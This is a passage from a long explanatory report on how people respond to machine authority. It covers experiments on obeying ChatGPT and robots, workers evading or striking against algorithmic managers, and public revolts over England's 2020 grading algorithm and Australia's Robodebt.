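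The best explanation is that people doubt the machine will get the decision right. This accounts for the large effect of accuracy on the choice of permit systems and for what people said about robot judges. It can also explain why even a cursory human check helps so much, if people assume that a person would spot an obvious blunder. But it doesn't explain why people still rated the mixed arrangement for the EU budget lower on having a say, even though elected politicians had the last word and people thought its results would be about as good. Proving that the machine was accurate would probably not remove that objection.

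In the earlier research that Lünich and colleagues review, some teams found that people considered AI decisions fairer than human ones, some found the opposite, and others found no difference.

### Imagined machines

People in these experiments react to a few hundred words at most. Horvath and colleagues point out that people outside experiments rarely get a tidy summary of a system's accuracy, cost and appeals process. They are more likely to get a letter refusing their claim. Few people consider how fair a procedure is while it is working in their favour.

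Most of the fieldwork is also old by the standards of the technology. The EU and permit experiments date from 2019 and the one on wind turbines from 2022. When Margalit and Raviv began in February 2023, only 15% of their participants were familiar with ChatGPT. People who pictured a crude scoring program in 2019 might now picture something that can hold a conversation and explain its decisions. That could make them more confident in its accuracy, or more afraid of losing control to it. The British experiment dates from 2025, but its AI mostly checks forms, processes claims and calculates risk scores.

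The decisions in these experiments, except the EU budget and perhaps the siting of wind turbines, also apply rules that somebody else made, so they are weak evidence about how people would judge machines that make the rules. The EU experiment suggests that people also object to a machine making rules alone, but its participants were 572 volunteers, 59% of them university-educated, who answered questions about a budget that few people follow. They might care more about who chose a tax rate or a speed limit, which would affect them more directly.

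## Do people obey when a machine gives the order?

People can call a machine's decision unfair and still do what the machine tells them. In a large online experiment, participants obeyed a pointless rule as often when told it came from ChatGPT as when told it came from another person. When robots have given orders face to face, people have usually obeyed them less than they obeyed human supervisors, though many still obeyed. Everyone in the laboratory experiments knew that human researchers were running them, so it is hard to tell whether they were accepting the machine's authority or the researchers'.

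### Twenty vanishing coins

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested 977 Americans on Prolific in December 2025. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The screen also showed a minus sign that would at some point change to a plus. The stated rule was to press the button only after the sign had changed.

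The sign changed after 12 seconds, but participants didn't know the timing in advance. Someone who stopped at once could keep $2, while someone who obeyed could keep at most 80 cents, so obeying cost $1.20. The researchers paid for only one of the study's four parts, drawn at random, which reduces the average cost to about 30 cents. As in the basic traffic-light task behind the CRISP framework, nobody enforced the rule and breaking it hurt no one. Breaking it didn't save time either, because people who stopped early had to wait out the remaining seconds.

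The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another American Prolific user had. Everyone had to answer a question about who chose it, and saw a reminder just before the coins began to vanish. Participants seem to have taken in what they were told. When asked on a five-point scale whether the rule felt as if it came from a real person, those told that a person chose it averaged 3.4, and those told that ChatGPT chose it averaged 2.5.

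Nearly the same share of participants obeyed ChatGPT's rule (64.3%) as obeyed the human's (63.9%). Before collecting the data, Suri and his colleagues had registered a prediction that more people would obey the human's rule. Participants also expected similar shares of others to obey, guessing 68% on average for ChatGPT's rule and 67% for the human's.

### How equal is equal?

The two rates differ by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.643 × 0.357 / 487 + 0.639 × 0.361 / 490), or about 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six points on either side of that difference. The data are therefore compatible with a true advantage of up to 5.6 points for the human or 6.4 points for ChatGPT.

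Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, which they set at 6.7 points or more. The test's 90% interval runs from about 4.7 points in the human's favour to 5.4 in ChatGPT's, so the two rules met the test's standard for equivalence.

The 6.7-point limit comes from *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. When the instructions named no source, so that the experimenter appeared to have set the rule, 57.8% of people obeyed, compared with 53.1% when the rule was attributed to another Prolific user. The experimenter's authority therefore seemed to add about 4.7 points, and 6.7 is the top of the 90% interval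 around that estimate. With a limit of 4.7 points, the ChatGPT experiment would have been slightly too small to establish equivalence.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how many people would obey a machine elsewhere. In the election study, 55% obeyed a rule attributed to an American whose politics were not given, nine points fewer than obeyed the human's rule in the ChatGPT experiment. The tasks were nearly the same, so differences in the sample, the date or small details of the design apparently affected obedience more than whether the rule came from a person or a machine.

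A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared ChatGPT with an anonymous Prolific user, who has no authority over anyone. It shows that people obey ChatGPT about as often as they obey such a stranger, but not whether they would obey it as they would a judge or a council.

### Distant but still obeyed

Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow Prolific user. They moved two circles on a screen, one for themselves and one for ChatGPT or the other user, until the overlap matched how close they felt. On a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 11 (almost complete overlap), closeness averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for a fellow user.

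This should have reduced obedience to ChatGPT, because in the election study 55.7% of people who felt close to the rule-setter obeyed, compared with 50.3% of those who felt distant. But the effect may be too small to detect. Each extra point of closeness in that study went with about one percentage point more obedience, so ChatGPT's deficit of nearly two points would reduce compliance by about two percentage points, which is well within the margin of error.

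Closeness had a clearer influence when participants said, with money depending on their answers, whether they would obey if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. When about half of the others disapproved, 70% of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT would obey its rule, compared with 51% of those who felt distant. Across all these answers, the share who would obey was about three points lower for ChatGPT than for the human. Accounting for closeness removed this gap, but a gap that small could easily be chance. People who readily feel close to strangers and chatbots may also simply be more inclined to follow rules.

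Opinions about AI did not predict who obeyed ChatGPT. Trust in the rule-setter did not explain the result either, and averaged just below the midpoint of the scale for both the machine and the human. In the surveys by Pickering and colleagues, however, people who liked AI were more willing to let it replace politicians. Attitudes that help predict whether people would accept a machine in charge may therefore not help much in predicting whether they would obey it, at least when the rule is trivial.

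### Orders from a robot

A robot in the same room is a different kind of test, because people who want to stop have to refuse it face to face. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) had participants do a tedious task, renaming computer files. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and whenever someone tried to stop, a supervisor urged them to go on. Each participant's supervisor was either a person in a lab coat or Nao, a small, childlike humanoid robot. The robot seemed to act on its own, but a researcher in the next room controlled it.

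Participants were told twice that they could quit at any time. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant kept objecting. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants worked to the end when a human gave the orders, compared with 46% when a robot did. Some argued with the robot but then went back to renaming files.

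The robot's body seems to have mattered little. A follow-up study, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared the humanoid with a disc-shaped robot and a computer server fitted with lights. Obedience was 46% for the humanoid, 38% for the disc and 50% for the server, and the researchers found no effect of the body. They suggest that how much authority people saw in the robot may matter more. If so, software would not need a face to be obeyed, though the groups were too small to settle this.

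A later Polish experiment used the same kind of task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Maj and colleagues found in 2025 that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human, according to SWPS University, where they did the work. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 230 people in each group, many more than most robot experiments have.

People working under the robot also got less done, renaming 224 files on average, compared with 355 under the human. The university also reports averages of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, but a few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the robot average, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. The number of files is therefore the better measure. Online workers in Margalit and Raviv's study also put less effort into a job when an algorithm had assigned it.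 Measuring only who stayed to the end would miss this reluctance.

Haring and colleagues (2021) measured how long people kept working at a difficult task, such as searching blurry radar images for targets, after they first wanted to stop. Civilians continued for about 21 minutes when a human coach urged them on and for less than 10 when a robot did. Military cadets, who might follow orders more readily, continued for about 28 minutes with a human and 8 to 11 with a robot.

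The gap does not appear in every experiment. In a study by Schneeberger and colleagues, either a person on a video call or an animated character told participants to do up to 18 embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% did all 18, whether the person or the character gave the instructions. Perhaps the person lost some authority by appearing only on a screen.

### A robot orders electric shocks

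*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. For ethical reasons, the Polish version stopped at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20.

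Eighteen of the 20 people instructed by the professor pressed all ten buttons, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by the robot. The refusals came late, at the seventh and ninth buttons under the professor and twice at the eighth under the robot, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. This is disturbing evidence that people will hurt someone on a robot's orders. The evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor is weak, because with groups of 20, a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

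Task length may help explain why people sometimes obey machines as much as humans and sometimes less. ChatGPT and the Polish robot did as well as humans at getting people to obey in short tasks, while the robots in the file and radar experiments did worse than humans in long ones, where people had time to grow bored and reconsider. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but if it is right, brief experiments will overstate how well a machine could keep people obeying over months or years.

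### When the machine checks up on people

A machine may also enforce a rule that people made. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Protte and Mir Djawadi had participants privately see a random number and report it, and higher reports earned more money. A human or machine auditor might check the report and punish a lie. Some participants knew exactly how the checks worked, while others had only a vague idea.

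When the checking process was clear, people lied about as much to a human auditor as to a machine. When it was vague, they lied more to the machine. Fewer people told small lies, and more either reported honestly or claimed as much as they could. This may be because people hope a human will overlook a small exaggeration but don't expect a machine to, so those who decide to cheat see little reason to hold back.

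Tax authorities have a reason to keep their methods secret, so that people can't learn to evade them. If the result carries over to real audits, secrecy could encourage some people to cheat on a larger scale when software does the auditing. The equal honesty under clear rules is weaker evidence about a machine's authority, because participants who feared a penalty had a reason to be honest whether or not they respected the auditor.

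### Are people obeying the researchers?

The main objection to these experiments is that participants may be obeying the researchers rather than the machine. They agree to join a study that people designed, on terms that people set, and they may wait for ChatGPT's sign or rename another batch of files for a robot because they think the researchers want them to.

The coins experiment is open to this objection because the researchers, not ChatGPT, wrote the rule. They described the task to ChatGPT in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would implement the rule, and it agreed in 45. The human rule-setters had also only agreed to the rule. In an earlier pilot, the researchers asked 291 Prolific users the same question, and 28% said they would implement it. Participants who read that ChatGPT or another user had "chosen" the rule could reasonably suspect that the researchers had written it.

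The election study is also consistent with the objection. Participants felt much closer to their own party's supporters than to the other party's, yet 52.6% obeyed a rule attributed to someone from their own party and 52.3% obeyed one attributed to an opponent. Suri and colleagues take this as a sign that people follow rules whoever sets them. But participants may also have cared little about the attribution because the researchers put the rule on the screen in every version.

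Researchers often deliberately give the robot authority in their experiments. *Authoritative Robots* calls this "extrinsically conferred authority", and one way to confer it is to have the robot lead the experiment. Cormier's team told participants they were helping the engineering department test its new robot, so anyone who walked out was also letting down the engineers. The team noticed that some participants seemed to shift the authority from the robot to a person. Others may have assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd.

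Some of the evidence counts against the objection that people were mainly obeying the experimenter. Naming another participant as the rule-setter lowered obedience by less than five points, which is surprisingly little if the objection is right. But the experimenter was still running the study and paying for it. Cormier's study provides better evidence, because participants were explicitly told they could quit. Some said they wanted to stop but kept renaming files when the robot demanded it, although they may have guessed that the researchers would rather they stayed.

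The robot got much less obedience than the human in the lab coat, so a machine doesn't seem to take on all the authority of whoever put it in charge. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes a similar result. The researcher Saunderson had a robot called Pepper help 32 volunteers with tasks such as memorising a sequence. Pepper persuaded people less when it was presented as the experimenter than when Saunderson was. Putting the robot in charge seems to have reduced its influence, although changing someone's answer in a memory task is not the same as giving an order.

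The problem partly remains outside the laboratory. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot at the exit of a building, where it told people which way to go. About 60% complied, though nobody had told them that the robot had any right to direct them. Many may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

People may also follow a machine because they think it knows something they don't. Science in Poland describes research on evacuating a burning building in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. They probably followed it because they thought it knew the way out, not because they felt a duty to obey it. People would stop obeying a machine for this reason if it lost its reputation for accuracy.

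Given this objection, none of these experiments shows people obeying a machine in its own right. The objection weakens them less as evidence about present governments, whose machines also borrow their authority from a council, a ministry or other human authority. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a machine that ruled with no person or institution behind it.

### How to separate the machine from its makers

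A better experiment would have four groups, varying whether a machine or a person wrote the rule and whether the researchers endorsed or disowned it. To disown a rule, the researchers would say that they had no part in writing it, did not mind whether anyone followed it, and could not see who did. The machine would have to invent its rule, because if it only approved one the researchers had written, they would still be partly responsible for it.

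Suppose 64% obeyed either rule when the researchers endorsed it, but without the endorsement 55% obeyed the person's rule and 45% the machine's. Obedience to the machine would then have depended more on the researchers than obedience to the person did. If both fell to 45%, the researchers' authority would matter equally for both. If neither fell, that would be strong evidence against the objection. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two falls would take about 720 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,900 in total, well under the size of the election study.

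The researchers could also contradict the machine. Participants might read ChatGPT's rule that they must wait, then a note from the researchers that they could stop whenever they liked. It would be harder to argue that anyone who still waited was obeying the researchers. A separate group would need to see the same note with a person's rule, because some people would probably wait out of respect for any rule.

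Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of rule tested. Suri and colleagues suggest studying rules that affect other people or raise moral questions, and letting participants vote on who sets the rules or reject a rule-setter. A vote would be especially useful because people who helped put a machine in charge may see its rules differently from people who had no say in the choice.

### From twenty seconds to twenty years

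Participants do the coins task once, and it takes 20 seconds. They never see the rule produce a bad result, don't have to keep following it, and have no time to find out whether other people are ignoring it. A government's rules apply every day, so people can form habits of obeying them, but they also have time to compare experiences and become angry.

The coins data give a rough idea of what could happen if people saw how others behaved. About 60% of participants said they would obey ChatGPT's rule if 61–80% of other people did, and about 52% if 41–60% did. If everyone acted on these answers and kept adjusting to what they saw, and nothing else changed, compliance would fall from 64% to about 53%. It would then hold steady, because the share of people willing to obey would match the share they saw obeying. The same calculation for the human's rule gives about 57%, but the difference could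 be chance.

Outside the laboratory, people who lost more than $1.20 might hold a grudge and complain to their neighbours. Some would find ways around the rule, which they have no chance to do in a 20-second task. Others might come to trust the machine after it had made sensible decisions for years. Researchers could study some of these effects by bringing the same people back each week and letting them challenge the machine's decisions.

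Participants can also walk out at any time, and the people renaming files for Nao would be finished in 80 minutes even if they stayed. This makes their obedience more impressive in one way, since so little held them there. It also means the experiments can't show what people do when the machine controls something they need and can't get elsewhere.

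## Why do workers evade or resist algorithmic managers?

Workers mostly resist algorithmic managers when the software scores them, ignores their circumstances and affects their pay. When it only gives them information about their own work, they often prefer it to a human supervisor. Many people deal with machine-applied rules every day at work, where breaking them can cost money. Unlike participants in the coins experiment, who earned more by ignoring ChatGPT's rule, a courier who ignores a delivery app may lose income needed for rent.

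Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning and tracking tasks and rewarding or punishing workers. *Algorithmic Management* notes that most employers combine software with human managers, and that scheduling is the most common use in Spain and Germany. Ride-hailing is a rare case where software does nearly all the managing. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in food delivery. The app offers an order to a nearby courier, who has a short time to accept or reject it. The app then tracks the courier by GPS and calculates the fee, and most complaints go to an automated system.

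### From lost freedom to defiance

Psychologists attribute some resistance to reactance, the urge to win back a lost freedom. Suppose a call-centre worker learns that software will score her calls. She expects it to mark her down for long pauses, so she stops pausing to think. She feels she has less choice in how she does her job. To get some control back, she may complain about the software, put in less effort or do exactly what it discourages.

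A human supervisor can provoke the same reaction. But Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, argue that software makes the loss of freedom feel greater, because people doubt that it can consider context and overestimate how well a human observer understands their intentions. One student monitored by exam software described trying to "become like a mannequin".

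Schlund and Zitek tested this in four experiments. In the first, 107 Americans described one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. On seven-point scales, they recalled less autonomy under the AI (2.8 versus 3.3) and a stronger wish to resist, for example by gaming the system (3.5 versus 2.9). The two occasions may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

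In the next two experiments, students invented ideas for a theme park while under surveillance on Zoom. After three minutes, either a research assistant or a supposed AI told each group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone. Among 157 students, 31% of those under the AI criticised the surveillance when asked for feedback, compared with 7% of those under the assistant. Those under the AI also came up with fewer ideas, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. But the assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI had sent a written message and stayed in the meeting throughout.

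A repeat with 117 students removed these differences and found similar but weaker results. Twelve percent criticised the AI and nobody criticised the human. Groups averaged 6.2 ideas under the AI and 7.7 under the human, and students under the AI also felt less autonomous. One student in the earlier experiment had complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". The complaint was fair, because the message arrived after three minutes whatever the group had done. The human assistant's message was timed the same way, but few students objected to it.

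The students' reduced sense of autonomy statistically explained why they criticized more, but not why they produced fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that they may have produced fewer because they found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating. Margalit and Raviv's workers, who put in less effort under an algorithm, may not have been defying it either. Reactance is therefore better supported as an explanation for complaints than for poor work.

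In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling products by phone while either software or a person analysed some of their calls. When the analysis was used to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the software (2.5 against 2.9). They were also slightly more inclined to quit (5.2 against 4.9), though that difference could be due to chance. When the analysis was used to give them feedback for their own development, neither difference was statistically significant.

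The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than who did it. When software did the monitoring, switching its purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by almost 0.9 points, about three times the gap between software and a person. But Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company presents monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people.

### Software as the lesser evil

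Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments with about 3,500 people that people accepted tracking more readily from an algorithm than from a person. In the first, 79% of students chose an algorithm over a human analyst to track them during a test. In the second, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a human analysed data from a badge that tracked their social interactions. They said they were more likely to accept the job with the algorithm (3.5 out of 7) than the one with the human analyst (2.7). With the algorithm, they expected to worry less about what others thought of them, and so to feel freer.

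Software also had the advantage in the other experiments. One compared monitoring by software, by a colleague in human resources and by a stranger at an outside firm. Among people who disliked being monitored, those monitored by software were the least inclined to quit and those monitored by the colleague were the most inclined. Perhaps people find monitoring worse when they might later meet the person looking at their data at work.

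"Acceptance" overstates some of these results. The business students' average rating of the algorithm was still below the midpoint of the scale. In the experiment with the colleague and the stranger, most people wanted no monitoring at all, but they minded software less than a person. 82% liked the situation at a firm that did no monitoring, compared with 47% at a firm that used software and about 41% at firms that used a person.

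### A poor judge, but a discreet one

The most obvious explanation for the difference between the two sets of experiments is that people like software as a source of information but not as an evaluator. Both used an imagined call centre. Raveendhran and Fast's participants could choose whether to wear a smartwatch that gave them feedback, and preferred software to a human analyst. Schlund and Zitek's participants had no choice, and preferred a human if the employer was evaluating them.

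Concern about tracking data being used for personnel decisions can't fully explain workers' resistance. Raveendhran and Fast told half of 1,101 employed Americans that the company would use the data only to help them develop, and the other half that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. Personnel decisions made tracking less popular, but people still preferred being tracked by software to being tracked by a human (2.9 against 2.6).

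In that experiment, though, the software analysed the data and the company made the decisions, so a worker could still hope that a manager would ask why the numbers looked bad. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people may accept tracking by software but object to software making personnel decisions alone. The tasks differed too. A badge that records conversations collects facts that people would be embarrassed for a colleague to see. Students inventing theme parks may be silent because they are thinking, and a machine could wrongly record that as idleness.

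Ignorance of context may explain both results. Software that doesn't understand a worker can neither think less of her nor make allowances for her. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) supports this explanation. It surveyed 435 crowdworkers in Europe, who do small jobs over the internet, in three waves. Workers who felt more closely watched by algorithms trusted the system less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. Feeling watched reduced trust and perceived fairness more, but raised privacy concerns less, among workers who also felt that the system ignored the context of their work.

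Workers' concerns about trust, fairness and privacy influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. Intentions only roughly predict what people do, and following the same workers over time doesn't prove that surveillance caused their distrust.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces fits Schlund and Zitek's findings better. Jansen et al. (2025, *Watched but not seen*) surveyed 3,089 employees in the Netherlands and found that those under heavier electronic monitoring felt less recognised at work. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues was not associated with feeling less recognised. Employers that rely on electronic monitoring may also treat their staff worse in other ways, so the monitoring itself may not be the cause. Still, workplace monitoring usually affects pay or promotion, so it is more like an evaluation than a feedback app.

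A better test would vary separately whether software or a manager makes the decision and whether workers can explain themselves first. If people object mainly because software misses context, they should prefer to be monitored by software and dislike it most when it punishes them without letting them explain. A delivery app, for example, may lower a courier's standing for a late order without taking into account that the lift was broken.

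### Theories and tricks

Couriers can't see how the app makes its decisions, so they develop theories from experience, compare them in online groups, and use them to decide what to try next. In one of the field studies that Dasgupta and colleagues review, Heiland found that some couriers regard the algorithm as neutral but flawed, while others see it as a tool of control and distrust the company behind it.

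The simplest tactic is to decline jobs. Some couriers reject an order hoping the app will offer a higher fee, though some platforms give less work to people who reject too many. Heiland also observed couriers using fake GPS devices to avoid penalties for working outside their zones. Others swap accounts or phones so that the app can't build an accurate record of them. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) notes that gig workers also conduct their own surveillance to protect themselves.

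Workers sometimes evade or resist algorithmic managers for reasons other than protest against being managed by a machine. A courier might turn down a badly paid order to bargain over pay, or mark a meal as delivered and keep it, taking it from the customer. Platform managers told Dasgupta and colleagues that they distinguish gaming, fraud and industrial action. This classification suits the companies, but the managers were right that a courier who fakes a location may take work from one who doesn't.

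When a trick earns workers more money, reactance isn't needed to explain it. Reactance would be a more convincing explanation if couriers broke rules when doing so cost them money, or kept breaking them after their pay improved. The field studies mostly describe people trying to earn more or avoid a penalty, which they might also do under a human dispatcher. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026) similarly criticises research on algorithmic management for focusing on technology and neglecting social relations at work.

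### Why so much resistance is hidden

*Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) describes covert resistance as hard-to-observe actions that undermine an organisation's attempts at control. Workers used it long before apps. For example, amusement-park workers have taken revenge on customers by yanking their seat belts painfully tight, which looks like ordinary attention to safety.

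Couriers have good reasons to keep their tricks secret. The platform can cut off their income by blocking their account, and most have no formal grievance procedure because the company treats them as independent contractors. A trick also stops working once the company discovers it. Some workers are frustrated but do nothing, often because they depend on the income and fear a penalty. In the platform's data, they may look like workers who are content.

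Platforms also find it hard to detect tricks among so many transactions. Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed 17 current and former managers from ten delivery platforms. The managers said they often discovered tricks by luck or from odd patterns in the data, and one described a delay of a week or two. A tactic that leaves no unusual pattern may never come to light, so neither the companies nor researchers can say how common evasion is.

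Once managers notice a trick, they usually try to make it impossible. When couriers rejected orders to push up fees, one platform capped offers at £45. It also began asking customers for a two-digit code at the door, because some couriers were marking orders as delivered without delivering them. The rate of such cases had been about 2%, and a manager said it fell to a tenth of that. Other measures include facial recognition and penalties that escalate from a warning to a permanent block.

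The fee cap and the face scans also apply to honest couriers. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit gaps in the system are in effect testing and debugging it for free, and may end up with less freedom than before. This account comes from managers, who may overstate how well their countermeasures work. One manager called the contest "cat and mouse", and another admitted that the company had ignored fraud in 2015 and 2016 because it prioritized growth.

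### When workers act together

A secret trick for evading an algorithmic manager is safest when few workers use it, and human managers sometimes noticed one only after couriers across a whole market had adopted it. But a strike needs large numbers and publicity, so workers have most reason to strike over a problem that affects all of them and that no individual can get around, such as a low base rate of pay.

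The recent disputes mostly fit this pattern. *Takealot delivery drivers switch off apps in Pretoria* (Thorne, 2026) reports that nearly 40 delivery drivers for the South African online retailer Takealot switched off their apps in Pretoria on October 9, 2026, but did not want their faces photographed. Their base rate had stayed at 27.50 rand a parcel for more than four years while fuel became more expensive, and nearly six months of negotiations had failed.

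Some strikers also object to how the apps work. In May 2026, hundreds of Mexican drivers and couriers stopped work for two hours to demand fair rates, a collective agreement and an end to unjustified deactivations, according to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026). To Vima's *Greek Food Delivery Workers Stage Four-Hour Strike* (2026) reported that fourteen unions joined a stoppage in October 2026 over pay, protections and greater transparency from the platforms.

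A strike can do little direct damage. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the company about 13,000, which the manager called "peanuts". When riders are scarce, the software can remove restaurants from the app, so customers see fewer options instead of waiting for late meals. Managers worried more about the company's reputation and its investors. One platform stopped updating its software during strikes so nobody could blame riders for a crash.

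The same manager thought that strikes happened only in Europe, because regulations elsewhere were too strict. India had one of the largest soon afterwards.

### India's ten-minute deliveries

The Indian dispute was about apps that promised to deliver groceries in ten minutes. According to Storyboard18, the platforms said they did not formally time riders, but delays could lead to lower ratings, reprimands and financial penalties. Executives had chosen the ten-minute promise, and the ratings put pressure on riders to meet it.

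Nearly 40,000 workers joined a flash strike on December 25, 2025, which reportedly disrupted 50–60% of services in many cities, according to The Tribune's *End 10-min delivery*. Unions called another strike for December 31, one of the busiest nights of the year, and Outlook Business' *No More 10-Minute Orders?* (2025) put the number due to take part at 170,000. The unions wanted the platforms to scrap ten-minute delivery, make payments stable and guarantee at least 40,000 rupees a month. One rider told The Tribune that a full-time worker could once earn 2,500 to 3,000 rupees a day, but now had only 700 or 800 left after petrol, food and maintenance.

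The second strike apparently did much less to stop deliveries. The Hitavada's *E-com, food delivery services largely unaffected by gig workers’ strike* reported that Swiggy had offered riders up to 10,000 rupees over two days. Zomato had offered up to 3,000 for the day and temporarily waived its penalties for refusing orders. Zomato's owner described this as standard practice for busy holidays. It also gave better terms to riders who worked on the day of the strike.

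The strikers still won a concession through the government. The unions had written to the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, who then met the platforms. The companies agreed to remove the ten-minute pledge from their branding and service commitments, according to NE Herald's *10-minute delivery dead! Govt crackdown forces Blinkit, Swiggy and Zomato to backtrack*. Outlook India's *Is Scrapping 10-Minute Delivery Enough To End Gig Workers' Exploitation?* (2026) reported that the government announced this on January 13, 2026, and that Blinkit, the largest of the grocery apps, changed its slogan.

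The pledge came quickly for a labour dispute, and no individual trick could have achieved it. But it concerned what the companies promised customers, and it did not give riders the monthly minimum they had asked for. In November 2026, *The price of convenience* (Shriram, 2026) still called these services "ten-minute delivery apps", though that may only be habit. The ratings matter more, because if a late order still lowers a rider's score, the rider has almost as much reason to hurry as before.

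## When does the public revolt against machine-made decisions?

Delivery riders can strike by switching off their apps, but students and benefit claimants have no work to withhold. When software decides their grades or debts, they have to appeal, sue, protest or vote. These revolts tend to succeed quickly when a decision hits many people at once, the victims can see what they have lost, and a minister can easily reverse it. All three conditions held for English students in August 2020, and they won in four days. Australian welfare recipients waited almost three years after the first public outcry, and Dutch parents waited longer.

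Most automated decisions never provoke a revolt, though, and several of the famous revolts were mainly about the policy that the machine carried out.

### Grades from a school's past

On March 18, 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of coronavirus. According to the *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Williamson also told Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual therefore couldn't simply accept teachers' predictions, which tend to be generous.

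For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got. They also ranked all the students taking each subject at their school. For most classes, Ofqual's model then ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls this the DCP approach, short for direct centre performance, where a "centre" is a school or college. In simplified form, the share of students at a school who would get a given grade or better was

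P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of students at the same school who reached that grade in the previous three years. To adjust for the new students' ability, the formula uses q, the share that their earlier exam results would predict, and p, the share that the same method would predict for the school's previous students. r is the proportion of the new students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

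Suppose 12% of a school's history students got an A or better in the past. This year's 25 students did somewhat better in their exams at 16 than earlier students did, so q is 16% and p is 12%. Ofqual has records for 90% of them. The formula gives 12 + 0.9 × (16 − 12), or 15.6%, which is about four students. If the teacher had predicted six As, the students ranked fifth and sixth would drop to a B, however good their own work was. This example leaves out a further national adjustment that Ofqual made.

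The method most disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak past results. Students in small classes fared better. Ofqual kept the teachers' grades where a school entered about five students or fewer in a subject, and blended them with the model's grades for entries of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

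Ofqual's figures, however, don't support the common story that the algorithm took grades from the poor and gave them to the rich. In its *Annex Q* (2020), the adjustments to teachers' grades were similar across social groups overall, though better-off students lost more at A and A* and poorer students lost more at the lower grades. Ofqual was defending its own model, and group averages can hide what happened to a brilliant student at a struggling school.

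When the results came out on August 13, The Guardian reported that Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments and raised only 2.2%. The share of A and A* grades had reached a record high of 27.9%, but students were comparing their grades with the ones their teachers had submitted rather than with previous years' results.

Students who had missed their university offers demonstrated outside the Department for Education, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. The Scottish government had set a precedent by abandoning similar downgrades two days before the English results. According to FE News' *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced on August 17 that students would receive the higher of their calculated grade and their teacher's grade. This raised the share of A and A* grades to more than 38%. Universities had to find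 places for thousands more students who now met their offers.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a system popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often cover a whole year. The system divided the year's earnings evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

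Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The tax office has a record of A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights, so Robodebt would treat her as having earned A$800 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, which is simpler than the real rules. Robodebt would then calculate that she was entitled to only A$150 a fortnight and owed A$4,550 for the 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing.

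Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need benefits. An analyst who studied averaging for the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that students fared especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

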